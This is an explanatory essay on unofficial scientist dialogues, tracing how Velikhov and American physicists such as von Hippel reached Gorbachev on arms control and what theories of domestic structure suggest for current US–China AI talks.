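# Access to Top Leaders and the Influence of Scientist Dialogues: Gorbachev's Advisers and US–China AI Talks

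## What scientist dialogues are and how their ideas reach a leader

Scientist dialogues are unofficial meetings at which scientists from rival states discuss dangers that their governments have not resolved, such as nuclear weapons or advanced artificial intelligence. The participants cannot sign agreements for their countries. Any effect they have on policy comes through people at home who hear about the discussions and have the power to act on them. American and Soviet physicists held such meetings for much of the Cold War, and Americans and Chinese now hold them on AI.

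In November 1983 Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a small non-governmental group, went to Moscow for one of these meetings. Earlier that year President Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a ballistic missile defence programme, and a committee inside the Soviet Academy of Sciences had written to ask whether American scientists still opposed such defences. The FAS replied that they did, and an invitation followed, according to von Hippel (2013), *Gorbachev’s unofficial arms-control advisers*. The visitors worried that their hosts might use them for propaganda. "We hoped they were influential but we didn't know," von Hippel says of their hosts in von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019), *Citizen Scientist*.

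When Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985, the Americans learned that the head of the committee, the fusion physicist Evgeny Velikhov, was advising him. The participants' accounts differ on when this began. In 2013 von Hippel wrote that Velikhov already belonged to Gorbachev's circle in 1983 and 1984. But von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, write that he became a close adviser only after accompanying Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984. If the later account is right, the Americans had not overlooked Velikhov's influence in 1983, because he became close to Gorbachev only about a year later.

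### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I means official talks between governments. American and Chinese envoys held their first Track I talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the two governments agreed to a new round at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Track II means unofficial talks between people who do not speak for their governments, such as scientists, scholars and former officials. Peter Jones, in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, traces the term to Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer who used it in 1981.

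Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some serving officials attend in a private capacity. In the United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, Jennifer Staats explains that these talks are attractive because officials can go beyond their talking points and try out a policy idea before their government commits to it.

The best-known Cold War example of Track II is the Pugwash Conferences, which have brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957. Von Hippel (1989) writes in *Arms Control Physics* that, in conversations in 1964, American scientists told Soviet colleagues that missile defences would not work well against a determined opponent. Two Soviet scientists who took part in Pugwash later became important advocates of the 1972 treaty limiting such defences.

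One example on AI is a meeting held in Thailand in the same month as the official Geneva talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a group that had taken up AI around 2018 and was now drafting standards for testing military AI systems. One of the Americans was Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

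Participants in "unofficial" dialogues vary considerably in their ties to government. Von Hippel led a private association, while Velikhov was a vice president of a state academy. The American team bound for Thailand met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to meet them again afterwards. The track labels show whether participants can commit their governments, but not how close they are to the people in charge.

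### The offices at the top

The most powerful post in the Soviet Union was General Secretary of the Communist Party. The General Secretary led the Politburo, the small top decision-making body, and could not simply ignore it. When Gorbachev asked its members about letting American seismologists monitor a nuclear test site, the hardliners objected strongly.

China also has a Communist Party General Secretary, currently Xi Jinping, and a Politburo, whose smaller Standing Committee holds the most authority. The State Council, the government's cabinet under the premier, runs the ministries and carries out the policy that the Party leadership sets. A Chinese scientist who advises a ministry may therefore have no direct access to the leaders who set policy.

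In the United States, the president makes foreign and security policy with the help of the National Security Council (NSC), which includes the vice president and the secretaries of state and defence. "The NSC" usually means its White House staff, who work under the national security adviser and prepare the papers and options that the president sees. Congress controls funding, and a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

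### Access is not influence

Access is a participant's ability to put an idea before a leader, in person, on paper or through staff. Influence means that a decision would have been different, or made later, without the participant's advice.

Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped develop the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had access to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev but failed to change his mind about nuclear testing. In the late 1950s, he tried to persuade Khrushchev to cancel some very large atmospheric tests or reduce their yield. He had estimated that each megaton exploded would give 10,000 people cancers or genetic disorders. Khrushchev dismissed the appeal, and in 1961 the Soviet Union carried out the largest nuclear test in history, at more than 50 megatons.

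Letters, visitor lists and minutes can document access, but judging influence requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, so even an apparent success can be hard to interpret. In October 1987 von Hippel and three West European analysts wrote to Gorbachev proposing that both alliances in Europe cut their tanks, strike aircraft and long-range artillery to equal, much lower levels. They received a reply a month later saying that the proposal was "very close to our understanding of the problem." In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw or disband large tank forces unilaterally, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces closely resembled the letter's proposal. However, von Hippel and Kurokawa record that several Soviet analysts were already arguing for the same approach, so the reply is equally consistent with Gorbachev having been persuaded by the letter or having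 already agreed with it.

Sometimes the idea starts with the government. Military-to-military talks between Washington and Beijing broke off after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the NSC staff, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that "we floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about how to restart them, and then took the matter back into formal channels. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks in 2023. The dialogues helped mainly by giving officials a place to test their own ideas, which is a weaker form of influence than scientists changing a leader's mind.

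### Five steps from a meeting to a policy

For an idea from a dialogue to become policy, five things have to happen in order:

1. The idea arises in the dialogue.
2. An intermediary, meaning a participant who passes on what was said to officials, takes it home.
3. A gatekeeper, meaning an official who controls which people and papers reach the leader, lets it through.
4. The leader accepts it.
5. The state carries it out.

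Thomas Neff, an MIT physicist who had written a book on uranium markets, had an idea that travelled most of this route in public. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, he proposed to Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that the highly enriched uranium from surplus warheads be diluted and sold as fuel for power plants. Mikhailov liked the idea and soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy, so the intermediary on the Russian side was himself a senior official. Neff publicised the plan in *The New York Times*, and officials in the Clinton administration and a Republican senator took it up. According to von Hippel and colleagues, the resulting deal turned 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from roughly 20,000 warheads, into about half the fuel that American power reactors used between 1993 and 2013.

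Most ideas don't get that far, and some never take shape. Shanahan says the American and Chinese participants in his dialogue were "talking past each other" about lethal autonomous weapons until both sides wrote down their definitions. Participants may also have reason to hold back. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn that conversations about advanced AI could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal what a country's systems can do. They recommend topics that avoid both risks.

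The second step fails when participants go home and don't tell anyone with influence. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, studied 79 unofficial Israeli–Palestinian initiatives and interviewed people who ran them. The organisers took great care to invite well-connected people, but most had only a vague idea of what their guests would do afterwards, and they showed little interest in how officials made decisions. In the American–Chinese military AI talks, a former senior US official told DefenseScoop that he and Shanahan could brief their old colleagues "over a beer". He could say only that "you hope the same thing happens" on the Chinese side. Von Hippel had been in much the same position in Moscow in 1983.

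A gatekeeper can stop an idea because it is unwelcome, or because nobody has assigned them to pass it on. Dalia Dassa Kaye's 2007 RAND study, *Talking to the Enemy*, found both problems in South Asia. Officials there often distrusted Track II, and its participants could reach them only through informal, ad hoc contacts.

Even if the idea reaches the leader, he can still reject it for reasons the scientist's argument does not address. Khrushchev wanted to show the United States the power of Soviet weapons as dramatically as possible, and an estimate of cancer cases did not address that aim.

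The last step can fail even after a leader has agreed. American and Soviet scientists worked for years towards a ban on all nuclear tests, and President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The Senate has never approved it, and the treaty is not in force because the United States and eight other states whose ratification is required have not ratified it. A state can still change what it does without completing the formal step. According to von Hippel and colleagues, every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with the treaty since 1998.

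Evidence from other conflicts suggests that ideas from dialogues rarely become policy. Kaye concluded that regional security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia seldom led to dramatic policy shifts, though they changed the thinking of many officers and experts. She did find some official measures between India and Pakistan that participants had first discussed in Track II, including an agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. Çuhadar and Dayton caution that practitioners hold firm beliefs about what helps ideas move from dialogues to governments, but that nobody had yet validated those beliefs.

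### Five kinds of access

The routes to a leader differ in how much a scientist can do with them.

1. A personal relationship. The leader knows and trusts the scientist, as Gorbachev did Velikhov. Such a person can speak up while a decision is still open, but the route lasts only as long as the trust does, or the leader's time in office.
2. An advisory post. Jerome Wiesner, later president of MIT, held one as President Kennedy's science adviser. The post brings regular contact and a claim to be consulted. It does not oblige the leader to follow the advice.
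3. Written reports. In 1984 Velikhov's committee published a study arguing that the Soviet Union should counter SDI with cheap countermeasures and not build its own version. Paper can carry a long technical argument, if the leader reads it. It can also arrive by a route that its authors never chose. In February 1987 the KGB bugged a conversation about arms control between Sakharov, von Hippel and a colleague, and the head of the KGB sent Gorbachev a transcript. Somebody, presumably Gorbachev, underlined parts of it.
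4. A ceremonial audience. The leader receives a delegation, hears prepared remarks and usually lets the press report the occasion. At one such event in the Kremlin in February 1987, von Hippel spoke for the scientists and the novelist Graham Greene for the creative artists.
5. Contact through a leader's staff. The scientist never meets the leader and instead talks to someone like Beran, whose job is to prepare the leader's decisions. Outsiders seldom see this kind of contact, and it may leave little public record.

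The ceremonial audience is the easiest of these to publicize, but the publicity is weak evidence of influence. In July 1986, after a scientists' conference in Moscow, Velikhov asked von Hippel to explain to Gorbachev how seismologists could detect a small nuclear test hidden behind an earthquake. Von Hippel remembers that Gorbachev "was reserved", but the story was on the front page of *Pravda*, the Party newspaper, the next day.

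That front-page picture does not establish that von Hippel influenced Gorbachev. Von Hippel guesses that the Soviet scientists chose him because "Chairman of the Federation of American Scientists" made him sound like the chairman of all American scientists. The meeting also could not have caused the policy under discussion, because Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests almost a year earlier. To show influence, a historian would need to know what the leader intended before the advice, when the advice reached him and what he then did differently.

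The publicity may still have served a purpose. Velikhov had organised the conference to show the Soviet leadership that the world was watching the test moratorium, and von Hippel suspects he wanted favourable coverage to strengthen Gorbachev against opponents in the Politburo and the military. If so, the visitors helped Gorbachev defend a decision he had already made.

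## Why the same access is worth more in some states than in others

American arms-control scientists of the 1980s could easily find someone in Washington to listen to them. In the Soviet Union, a few leaders made the decisions and could ignore everyone else, including scientists. The two groups of scientists shared many ideas, yet those ideas changed Soviet policy sooner and more deeply than American policy.

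The political scientists Thomas Risse-Kappen and Matthew Evangelista both trace this difference to domestic structure, meaning how centralized a state's decision-making is and how strongly society can pressure decision-makers. Risse-Kappen compared three countries, while Evangelista followed one as its structure changed.

### The same ideas in three countries

Risse-Kappen (1994), in *Ideas do not float freely*, argues that the usual explanations of how the Cold War ended may show why Gorbachev wanted new ideas, but not why he chose the ones he did. The Soviet economy was declining, and nuclear weapons made military adventures too dangerous, so Soviet leaders had good reason to change course. But they had several ways to do so. Gorbachev could have gone back to the limited arms control of the 1970s, for example, and China's leaders, under roughly similar domestic conditions, reformed their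 economy while keeping their repressive political system.

Risse-Kappen argues that some of the ideas behind Gorbachev's foreign policy came from a loose network of American arms controllers, West European peace researchers, Social Democratic politicians, and Soviet scientists and foreign-policy analysts. One of the network's ideas was common security, the claim that neither side in a nuclear stand-off can be safe unless the other also feels safe. Another was nonoffensive defence, organising an army so that it can repel an invasion but can't launch one.

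Egon Bahr, a German Social Democrat, introduced the idea of common security to the Palme Commission, an international group of mostly elder statesmen founded in 1980 and named after the former Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. Its Soviet member, Georgii Arbatov, ran Moscow's institute for the study of the United States and Canada and later belonged to Gorbachev's inner circle of foreign-policy advisers. The commission published its report in 1982. In February 1986 Gorbachev told a Party congress that between the Soviet Union and the United States "security can only be mutual."

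Gorbachev acknowledged that his ideas resembled those in the Palme report. Risse-Kappen concedes that Gorbachev may have cited respectable foreigners to justify views he already held, but thinks this is probably not the full explanation, because Gorbachev had few firm convictions about foreign policy before he took office. Risse-Kappen also doubts that anyone can separate persuading a leader from giving him a justification for what he already believed. This concession is a serious problem for measuring influence, because only persuasion changes what the leader would have done.

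According to Risse-Kappen, supporters of an idea from abroad need a channel into the political system and domestic partners who can put together a winning coalition. A state's domestic structure determines how hard each is to get.

Getting an idea accepted in the Soviet Union was very hard at first, because only the top leaders' views counted. But once they accepted it, its supporters didn't have to win over voters, a legislature or rival parties. Common security, for example, became Soviet policy less than four years after the Palme report.

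Scientists could get access more easily in the United States than in the Soviet Union, but had more difficulty turning it into policy. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, worked with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' main nuclear test sites, to show that inspectors could verify a test ban. The project's supporters quickly got a hearing in Congress, and in autumn 1986 the House of Representatives passed an amendment calling for a one-year halt to testing. The Reagan administration, congressional Republicans and leading Democrats, including Senator Sam Nunn, then defeated the amendment.

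The arms controllers did better when they defended the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. This time Nunn, much of Congress and the European allies were on their side, and the treaty survived. Risse-Kappen says it is unclear whether the arms controllers were the most important members of this coalition. Common security remained a minority view in Washington.

West Germany fell between the two. Its political parties, churches and trade unions were harder for newcomers to enter than the American Congress, but once they adopted an idea, they tended to keep it. The idea of common security took about ten years to spread from peace researchers and Social Democrats to Helmut Kohl's conservative government, whose own voters had come to like it. German leaders therefore welcomed Gorbachev's language early, while the new Bush administration still described its policy as "status quo plus" in early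 1989.

The comparison is suggestive, but the three countries differed in much more than their institutions. West Germany lay on the front line, and Americans had spent decades regarding the Soviet Union as the enemy. Risse-Kappen counts such beliefs as part of domestic structure. Under his theory, either scattered institutions or hostile beliefs could therefore explain why common security failed in Washington, and three cases are too few to tell which mattered more. The timings also depend on the starting date. The Soviet Union looks much slower if one counts from 1957, when its scientists began hearing Western arms-control ideas at Pugwash.

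### The paradox of state strength

*The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista 1995) avoids some of these problems by comparing the Soviet Union with itself. Advisers struggle to reach the leader of a centralized state, but one who does can see his proposal become policy quickly. When the state loosens its control, activists can campaign more freely, but the leader no longer has the same power to put their ideas into effect.

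Earlier scholars would have expected Soviet nuclear policy to be among the things American scientists could least affect. In a companion chapter, *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995), Evangelista points out that these scholars had looked for foreign influence mainly in democracies and on subjects other than national security.

Evangelista's 1999 book *Unarmed Forces* covers the period from Khrushchev to Yeltsin, drawing on Russian archives and interviews. He concludes that scientists, physicians and peace activists at times played a crucial part in steering Soviet policy towards moderate responses, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. This helps to explain why access to Soviet leaders could be so valuable, since a leader who distrusted the military's advice on weapons had few other experts to ask.

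Gorbachev's political reforms weakened central control after about 1989 and allowed elected deputies, independent movements and a much freer press. A large anti-testing movement grew in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had its main nuclear test site, and thousands of people demonstrated in the capital, Alma-Ata, in 1990. Soviet scientists could not have organised a movement like this in the early 1980s.

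*Arms Control Today*, an American journal, reported in April 1990 that the Soviet Union would close a test site, which suggests that public pressure had some effect. But military officers in the new parliament argued for continued testing unless the United States also stopped, and in October the leaders of the Arkhangelsk region were protesting against a nuclear test on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Five years after Gorbachev halted all Soviet tests by decree in 1985, a mass movement with far more freedom could not secure another halt.

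The Kazakh movement also had no effect on American testing plans, and few Americans heard of it. According to Evangelista, Velikhov joked about flying 100,000 Kazakhs to Washington, with or without visas, to demonstrate at the White House.

Opponents of disarmament gained from the reforms too. In August 1989 a Soviet major general published an article in an armed forces journal under a title that translates roughly as "On the sufficiency of defence and the shortage of competence". Supporters of missile defence could now look for partners abroad, as the scientists had done. In November 1990 the American analyst Keith Payne cited a Soviet military journal as a sign that Moscow was growing more accepting of such defences. Evangelista writes of "transnational antidisarmament coalitions", and accepts that the end of the Cold War, as well as the change inside the Soviet state, encouraged them.

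Much changed at once between 1985 and 1991. The Soviet economy was failing, Gorbachev was losing authority, and the United States had refused to join his halt to nuclear testing. Any of these might have made the scientists less effective, even without a change in domestic structure.

Still, the firsthand account of Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, supports one part of the mechanism. He wrote that the reformers had kept sending out directives from above, but that people carry these out only if they share the leaders' interests or feel bound by "obedience and fear". Otherwise "the directive does not work." An adviser could therefore keep his access to the leader while that access lost much of its value, because the leader could no longer make the state obey.

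### What the two theories predict

The two authors' arguments have fairly clear implications for two kinds of state, though neither author set out to predict how dialogues on other subjects would fare.

| | Centralized one-party state | Presidency with many centres of power |
|---|---|---|
| Risse-Kappen | An idea has almost no effect until it reaches the top leaders and fits what they already want. Policy can then change quickly, without public support. | Scientists soon find a sympathetic official or legislator. Policy changes only if they build a coalition, and may change back when it breaks up. |
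| Evangelista | Access is valuable because the leader can enforce a decision. If power disperses, scientists can speak more freely and achieve less. | One powerful supporter, even the president, carries an idea only part of the way. If power became more concentrated, access would be harder to get and worth more. |

In a one-party state, years without visible effect are weak evidence that a dialogue has failed, because they would look the same whether or not a new leader would later adopt the idea. A single well-placed participant may matter more than a delegation, and the theory gives little reason to judge a dialogue by the number of its meetings or published statements.

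Access to a president should produce many small signs of interest and fewer large changes. Protecting an existing policy should also be easier than starting a new one, because its defenders can block a change by winning in any one of the places where its opponents must win. The American arms controllers' record in the 1980s fits this, but two cases are weak evidence.

Dispersed power can also limit how much top officials' views affect a project. The seismic project needed visas and export licences from the American government, whose top officials mostly disliked it. But middle- and low-level officials handled much of the paperwork under ordinary rules. Evangelista reports that exports of sensitive equipment went through rather smoothly, while visas, which should have been routine, ran into trouble. The project went ahead despite the opposition of top officials, and their support might not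 have speeded it up.

A state's structure only partly determines who gets access to its leaders. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, a set of slides for a physics conference, Evangelista (2023) notes that Soviet scientists had privileged access because leaders respected them, while American scientists had to compete with other groups. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have similar access, and whether China's leaders could carry out their advice if the security establishment objected. The leaders of a one-party state as centralized as the Soviet Union might still prefer to listen to generals, economists or company executives.

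### Why one leader listens and another does not

Leonid Brezhnev ruled through much the same centralized system as Gorbachev did in his first years. Yet Risse-Kappen finds that contacts between Soviet experts and Western arms controllers had almost no effect on Soviet foreign policy before Gorbachev. Centralization therefore can't by itself explain why these contacts had more influence under Gorbachev.

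Western military pressure doesn't explain the change in Soviet policy under Gorbachev either. Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country between Brezhnev and Gorbachev, faced a similarly weak economy and the same American arms build-up. Yet under them the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in 1983 and began producing and deploying nuclear weapons faster.

Brezhnev's record is less uniform than Risse-Kappen suggests. According to *The End of the Cold War*, Abrams's (2001) review of *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista traces a growing understanding that missile defences could fuel the arms race, which culminated in the 1972 treaty. In a Soviet memorandum written that year, the academician M. Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the missile-defence treaty and the ban on biological weapons. He was reporting to the presidium of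 the Academy of Sciences, whose members took part in Pugwash, so he had a reason to exaggerate. But even if he did, a closed state under an unadventurous leader seems to have taken some advice on one subject and not on others.

The American record presents the same difficulty. President Clinton reversed the testing policy of Reagan and Bush in 1993, and Evangelista says the reversal owed a great deal to von Hippel and to Christopher Paine and Thomas Cochran of the NRDC. Their influence grew while that of their Russian counterparts declined. American institutions had hardly changed since 1986, when Congress and the administration had defeated the same cause, but voters had elected a different president.

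Risse-Kappen replies that we can infer from centralization how much a leader's beliefs will matter, but must then examine the beliefs themselves. Gorbachev wanted domestic reforms that resembled those of European Social Democrats, which may have made him readier to trust their ideas on security. This reply is plausible and resolves the contradiction in the theory, but it means we can't predict whether a leader will listen from the structure of the state alone. We must also study the leader.

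A second reply comes from research on how governments take up new proposals. A window of opportunity is a period when leaders are willing to reconsider a policy, perhaps because it has failed or a new leader has taken over. A policy entrepreneur promotes a ready-made proposal and tries to present it as a way to solve a problem the leader cares about. The political scientist John Kingdon developed these ideas in a 1984 book, and Jeff Checkel applied them to Gorbachev's foreign policy.

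Checkel's main example is IMEMO, a Moscow institute of economics and international relations. Its researchers had spent years developing a view of world politics that relied less on class struggle and more on interdependence between countries. Aleksandr Yakovlev, who was close to Gorbachev, became its director in 1983. When Gorbachev took power and began looking for a different foreign policy, Yakovlev and his successor, Yevgeny Primakov, could supply one. International events also affected how much opportunity they had to do so.

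This account explains the timing better than structure alone, because the ideas were available long before top leaders used them. It also fits smaller decisions, such as Gorbachev's extension of his halt to nuclear testing. The scientists already supported the halt, and Evangelista thinks the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 probably influenced Gorbachev's decision to extend it.

This explanation can become circular if a historian infers from a policy change that a window must have been open. To avoid this, historians have to identify windows by something other than the result, such as a succession, an accident or a public failure, and then count the windows in which policy did not change. Evangelista's book takes a step in this direction by including cases with and without favourable windows, and cases in which Soviet policy did not become more moderate.

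The influence of entrepreneurs is also hard to judge, because a leader who promotes advisers he agrees with will appear to be following their advice. Gorbachev, for example, moved Yakovlev from IMEMO to a more powerful Party job because he wanted an ally there. Checkel accepts that ideas gain influence partly because leaders want them, so an adviser's prominence is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. To show that Yakovlev changed Gorbachev's mind, we would want a case in which the two initially disagreed.

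### Close to power or free to think aloud

If access to the top matters so much in a centralized state, organisers have a reason to invite people close to the leader. But participants closer to power risk more by departing from the official line, and a dialogue in which everyone repeats official positions adds little to official Track I talks.

The Soviet Communist Party took an interest in who went to such meetings. In January 1960 the president of the Academy of Sciences wrote to the Party's Central Committee to propose sending a delegation to a Pugwash meeting in Geneva, and the committee's Secretariat considered the proposal the next month. Scientists who travelled on these terms were well placed to report back. Millionshchikov's 1972 memorandum described this as the purpose of Pugwash, which brought together knowledgeable people who could "unofficially inform those government bodies"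 that dealt with the same problems.

Soviet experts were not well placed to agree with a foreigner. When West Europeans began to discuss nonoffensive defence, even civilian Soviet experts reacted with hostility. Risse-Kappen notes that their publications became more sympathetic only after Gorbachev took power. Some had probably changed their minds, and others may have finally felt free to write what they thought. A West European talking to a Soviet expert in 1983 had no good way to tell whether he privately agreed.

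The Arbatov family illustrates the trade-off, though one family can't prove it. Georgii Arbatov belonged to Gorbachev's inner circle and was not among the most radical reformers. His son Alexei, who headed a disarmament department at IMEMO, was far more radical.

Some Americans were far enough from government to say things that no official could. When Jeremy Stone of the FAS visited Moscow in April 1985, his hosts were arguing that there could be no disarmament if the United States went ahead with SDI, its missile defence programme. Stone told them they had this backwards, and suggested that cuts in offensive weapons would themselves remove the political support for SDI in the United States. He could advise a rival state on how to defeat his own president's programme because he spoke for nobody in the administration.

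The drawback was that Stone could not promise anything. Track 1.5 talks are meant to address this problem by including officials, but they depend on how freely the officials' superiors let them express private opinions. Participants from opposition parties run a different risk. German Social Democrats who met Communist parties in the early 1980s helped make on-site inspection acceptable in the East, but their meetings also made official Soviet proposals seem more respectable.

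Americans have sometimes been independent first and close to power later. Around 1960 the Harvard–MIT Arms Control Seminar included Jerome Wiesner, McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger, all of whom went on to work in the White House. They could argue freely as professors and use what they had learned once they became officials. Soviet scientists had to keep the leadership's trust while they were still developing their ideas, because they could not wait for an election to bring them into government.

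## How Soviet scientists reached Gorbachev

In November 1983, von Hippel wondered whether his Moscow hosts had any influence. Evgeny Velikhov later told the Canadian sociologist Metta Spencer that he had by then been advising Soviet leaders for several years, starting under Leonid Brezhnev (*Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*). He also said he had helped bring about a halt to Soviet anti-satellite tests only three months before the Americans arrived.

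### Velikhov before Gorbachev

Velikhov began working at the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy in 1956, while he was still a student. The physicist Roald Sagdeev, who worked there too, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) that Velikhov was running a division of several hundred people by about age 30. He also developed powerful lasers, which interested the armed forces and brought him into contact with the weapons industry. Some promoters of space weapons envisioned using lasers, so Velikhov was an obvious person to ask about them.

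Velikhov told Spencer that in 1978 or 1979 the missile designer Vladimir Chelomei tried to sell Brezhnev a missile defence system of orbiting interceptors. Velikhov said he was asked to examine the plan and, by his own account, the review ended the project: "We found all the holes in it and we stopped this activity in 1979." Von Hippel and colleagues agree that the leadership invited Velikhov to join its reviews of missile defence, and that the reviews exposed the systems' weaknesses. But they date a proposal for orbiting interceptors to the early 1980s and don't name its author. Either one account has the date wrong or designers proposed such a system more than once.

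Velikhov's contacts with Americans grew alongside this work. Nikolai Inozemtsev, who ran the Moscow institute IMEMO, brought him into the Soviet group that met regularly with a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. Velikhov became chairman of the Soviet group. In 1983 he founded the separate Committee of Soviet Scientists because, he said, the FAS and similar groups did not want to deal with the official Academy. The new committee was itself part of the Academy, so it gave those groups a less official partner with the same connections.

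In March 1983, a week before Reagan announced SDI, the two academy groups met in Washington and discussed a ban on weapons in space. One of the Americans, the physicist Richard Garwin, wrote to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, outlining a possible treaty. Velikhov went home and raised the matter with Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior officer who later headed the General Staff. In August Andropov announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing anti-satellite weapons.

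If Velikhov is right, an idea from a dialogue led to a decision in about five months, through an intermediary who knew which military officer to approach. The announcement was public, but the account of Akhromeyev's role relies on Velikhov's recollection fourteen years later. Garwin's letters may also have influenced the decision, and Andropov may have had his own reasons for it.

Velikhov's memory was not always accurate. He thought he had met von Hippel in Amsterdam in June 1983, but von Hippel remembers first meeting him in Moscow that November. Velikhov also remembered von Hippel joining a visit to a Siberian radar station, though von Hippel says he wasn't there. These errors don't disprove the story about Akhromeyev, but they are a reason not to rely on its details.

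At the end of 1983 the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, asked Velikhov to chair a study of SDI. The report, still secret in 1997, described the flaws in laser and beam weapons. Velikhov admitted that it failed to persuade officials in the Central Committee and in the defence and foreign ministries, who thought the Americans were so far ahead that they would build the system anyway. These officials later pressed their view on Gorbachev. "I was not strong enough to counteract it," Velikhov said. His account of this failure is easier to believe than his accounts of his successes, because he had little reason to invent it.

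Velikhov's access varied with the leader. Sagdeev recalls that Andropov brought Velikhov into working groups that discussed critical problems for the Politburo. Velikhov was optimistic until Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. Relations with Washington then worsened, and Andropov fell ill. According to Sagdeev, the next leader, Konstantin Chernenko, signed letters to Garwin and the astronomer Carl Sagan at Velikhov's urging. Velikhov spoke of Chernenko's time in office with contempt.

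### An adviser without a post

Velikhov got to know Gorbachev through the Party, because it was the Central Committee that invited him on the December 1984 trip to Britain.

"I had no official position in the Gorbachev time," Velikhov told Spencer. He presumably meant that he never joined Gorbachev's staff, since he was still a vice president of the Academy. Gorbachev didn't have to consult him, and Velikhov had to use whatever chances he got to talk to him.

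In the summer of 1986, American seismologists began setting up instruments near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington who had become a Central Committee secretary, had promised Velikhov his support, but when the Politburo discussed the project, its members wanted more study. Velikhov gave two accounts of what happened next. In one, he waited until everyone else had left and asked Gorbachev what to do. Gorbachev gave no clear decision, and Velikhov took this as permission to carry on. In the blunter version he told von Hippel, Gorbachev suggested stopping and Velikhov replied that the Americans were already there. In both accounts, Velikhov could speak to Gorbachev alone after the Politburo had objected.

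Velikhov also spoke privately with Gorbachev about Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had released from internal exile in December 1986. Velikhov said a Politburo member told him that Sakharov had regained all his rights except permission to travel abroad. Velikhov was furious and told Gorbachev that the restriction was a big mistake. Gorbachev then appointed a commission, with Velikhov as a member, which recommended letting Sakharov travel.

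Sakharov's account supports part of this story. In October 1988 he told reporters that the leaders of a foundation he and Velikhov belonged to had raised the question with "decision-makers" and received a positive response, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). He did not mention a private talk with Gorbachev, so that detail still depends on Velikhov's account. But the request clearly came from the foundation, and Sakharov made his first visit to the United States soon afterwards.

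Velikhov's easy access to Gorbachev could also spread mistakes. In 1987 Gorbachev wanted a treaty to limit nuclear missiles on ships, so inspectors would need a way to detect the warheads. The director of a geochemistry institute told Velikhov that they could do this from miles away, because neutrons from a warhead would turn some of the argon in the air into a detectable radioactive form. Sagdeev wanted to calculate whether the signal would stand out from background radiation. Velikhov agreed, but he had already told Gorbachev, who announced the supposed breakthrough to the world.

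Velikhov had gone to Gorbachev in person with an idea he hadn't checked. Several scientists, including the director of one of the two Soviet weapons laboratories, wrote to Gorbachev that the method could not work, but they had to rely on the bureaucracy to deliver their letter. Sagdeev says red tape helped keep it from Gorbachev.

### Bringing foreigners into the room

Velikhov also brought foreign scientists to Gorbachev. Von Hippel attended three of these meetings. At the first, in July 1986, he explained how to detect a nuclear test hidden by an earthquake, using an overhead projector and a seismogram that a Norwegian station had recorded in 1979. Only the earthquake was visible at roughly 1 to 3 hertz, but at roughly 3 to 5 hertz its signal was much weaker and a half-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan stood out.

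The second meeting grew out of a conference in February 1987. Velikhov had planned a forum for scientists to discuss Gorbachev's proposal to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. It turned into eight simultaneous forums, including ones for doctors, business people, and writers and actors. The Soviet airline Aeroflot sent a plane for the Americans, including Gregory Peck and Yoko Ono. Gorbachev addressed about 1,500 guests.

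Sakharov spoke at the scientists' forum on 14 February. The Los Angeles Times' *Sakharov Links Human Rights to Arms Cuts* (1987) describes a ten-minute talk in which he called for freedom of speech, travel and emigration, and praised Gorbachev's greater openness. He also argued at the forum that the Soviet Union should stop making nuclear cuts depend on limits to SDI, which several Soviet strategists heavily criticised.

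Two days later, von Hippel summarised the scientists' conclusions for Gorbachev in the Kremlin and included Sakharov's recommendations. On the way there, he had shared a car with Andrei Kokoshin, a military specialist on Velikhov's committee, who urged him to say more about nonoffensive defence. They drafted a couple of sentences together. An American was therefore giving Gorbachev advice from two Soviet citizens, one of them a recently released dissident, and Gorbachev could hear it as the view of an international gathering.

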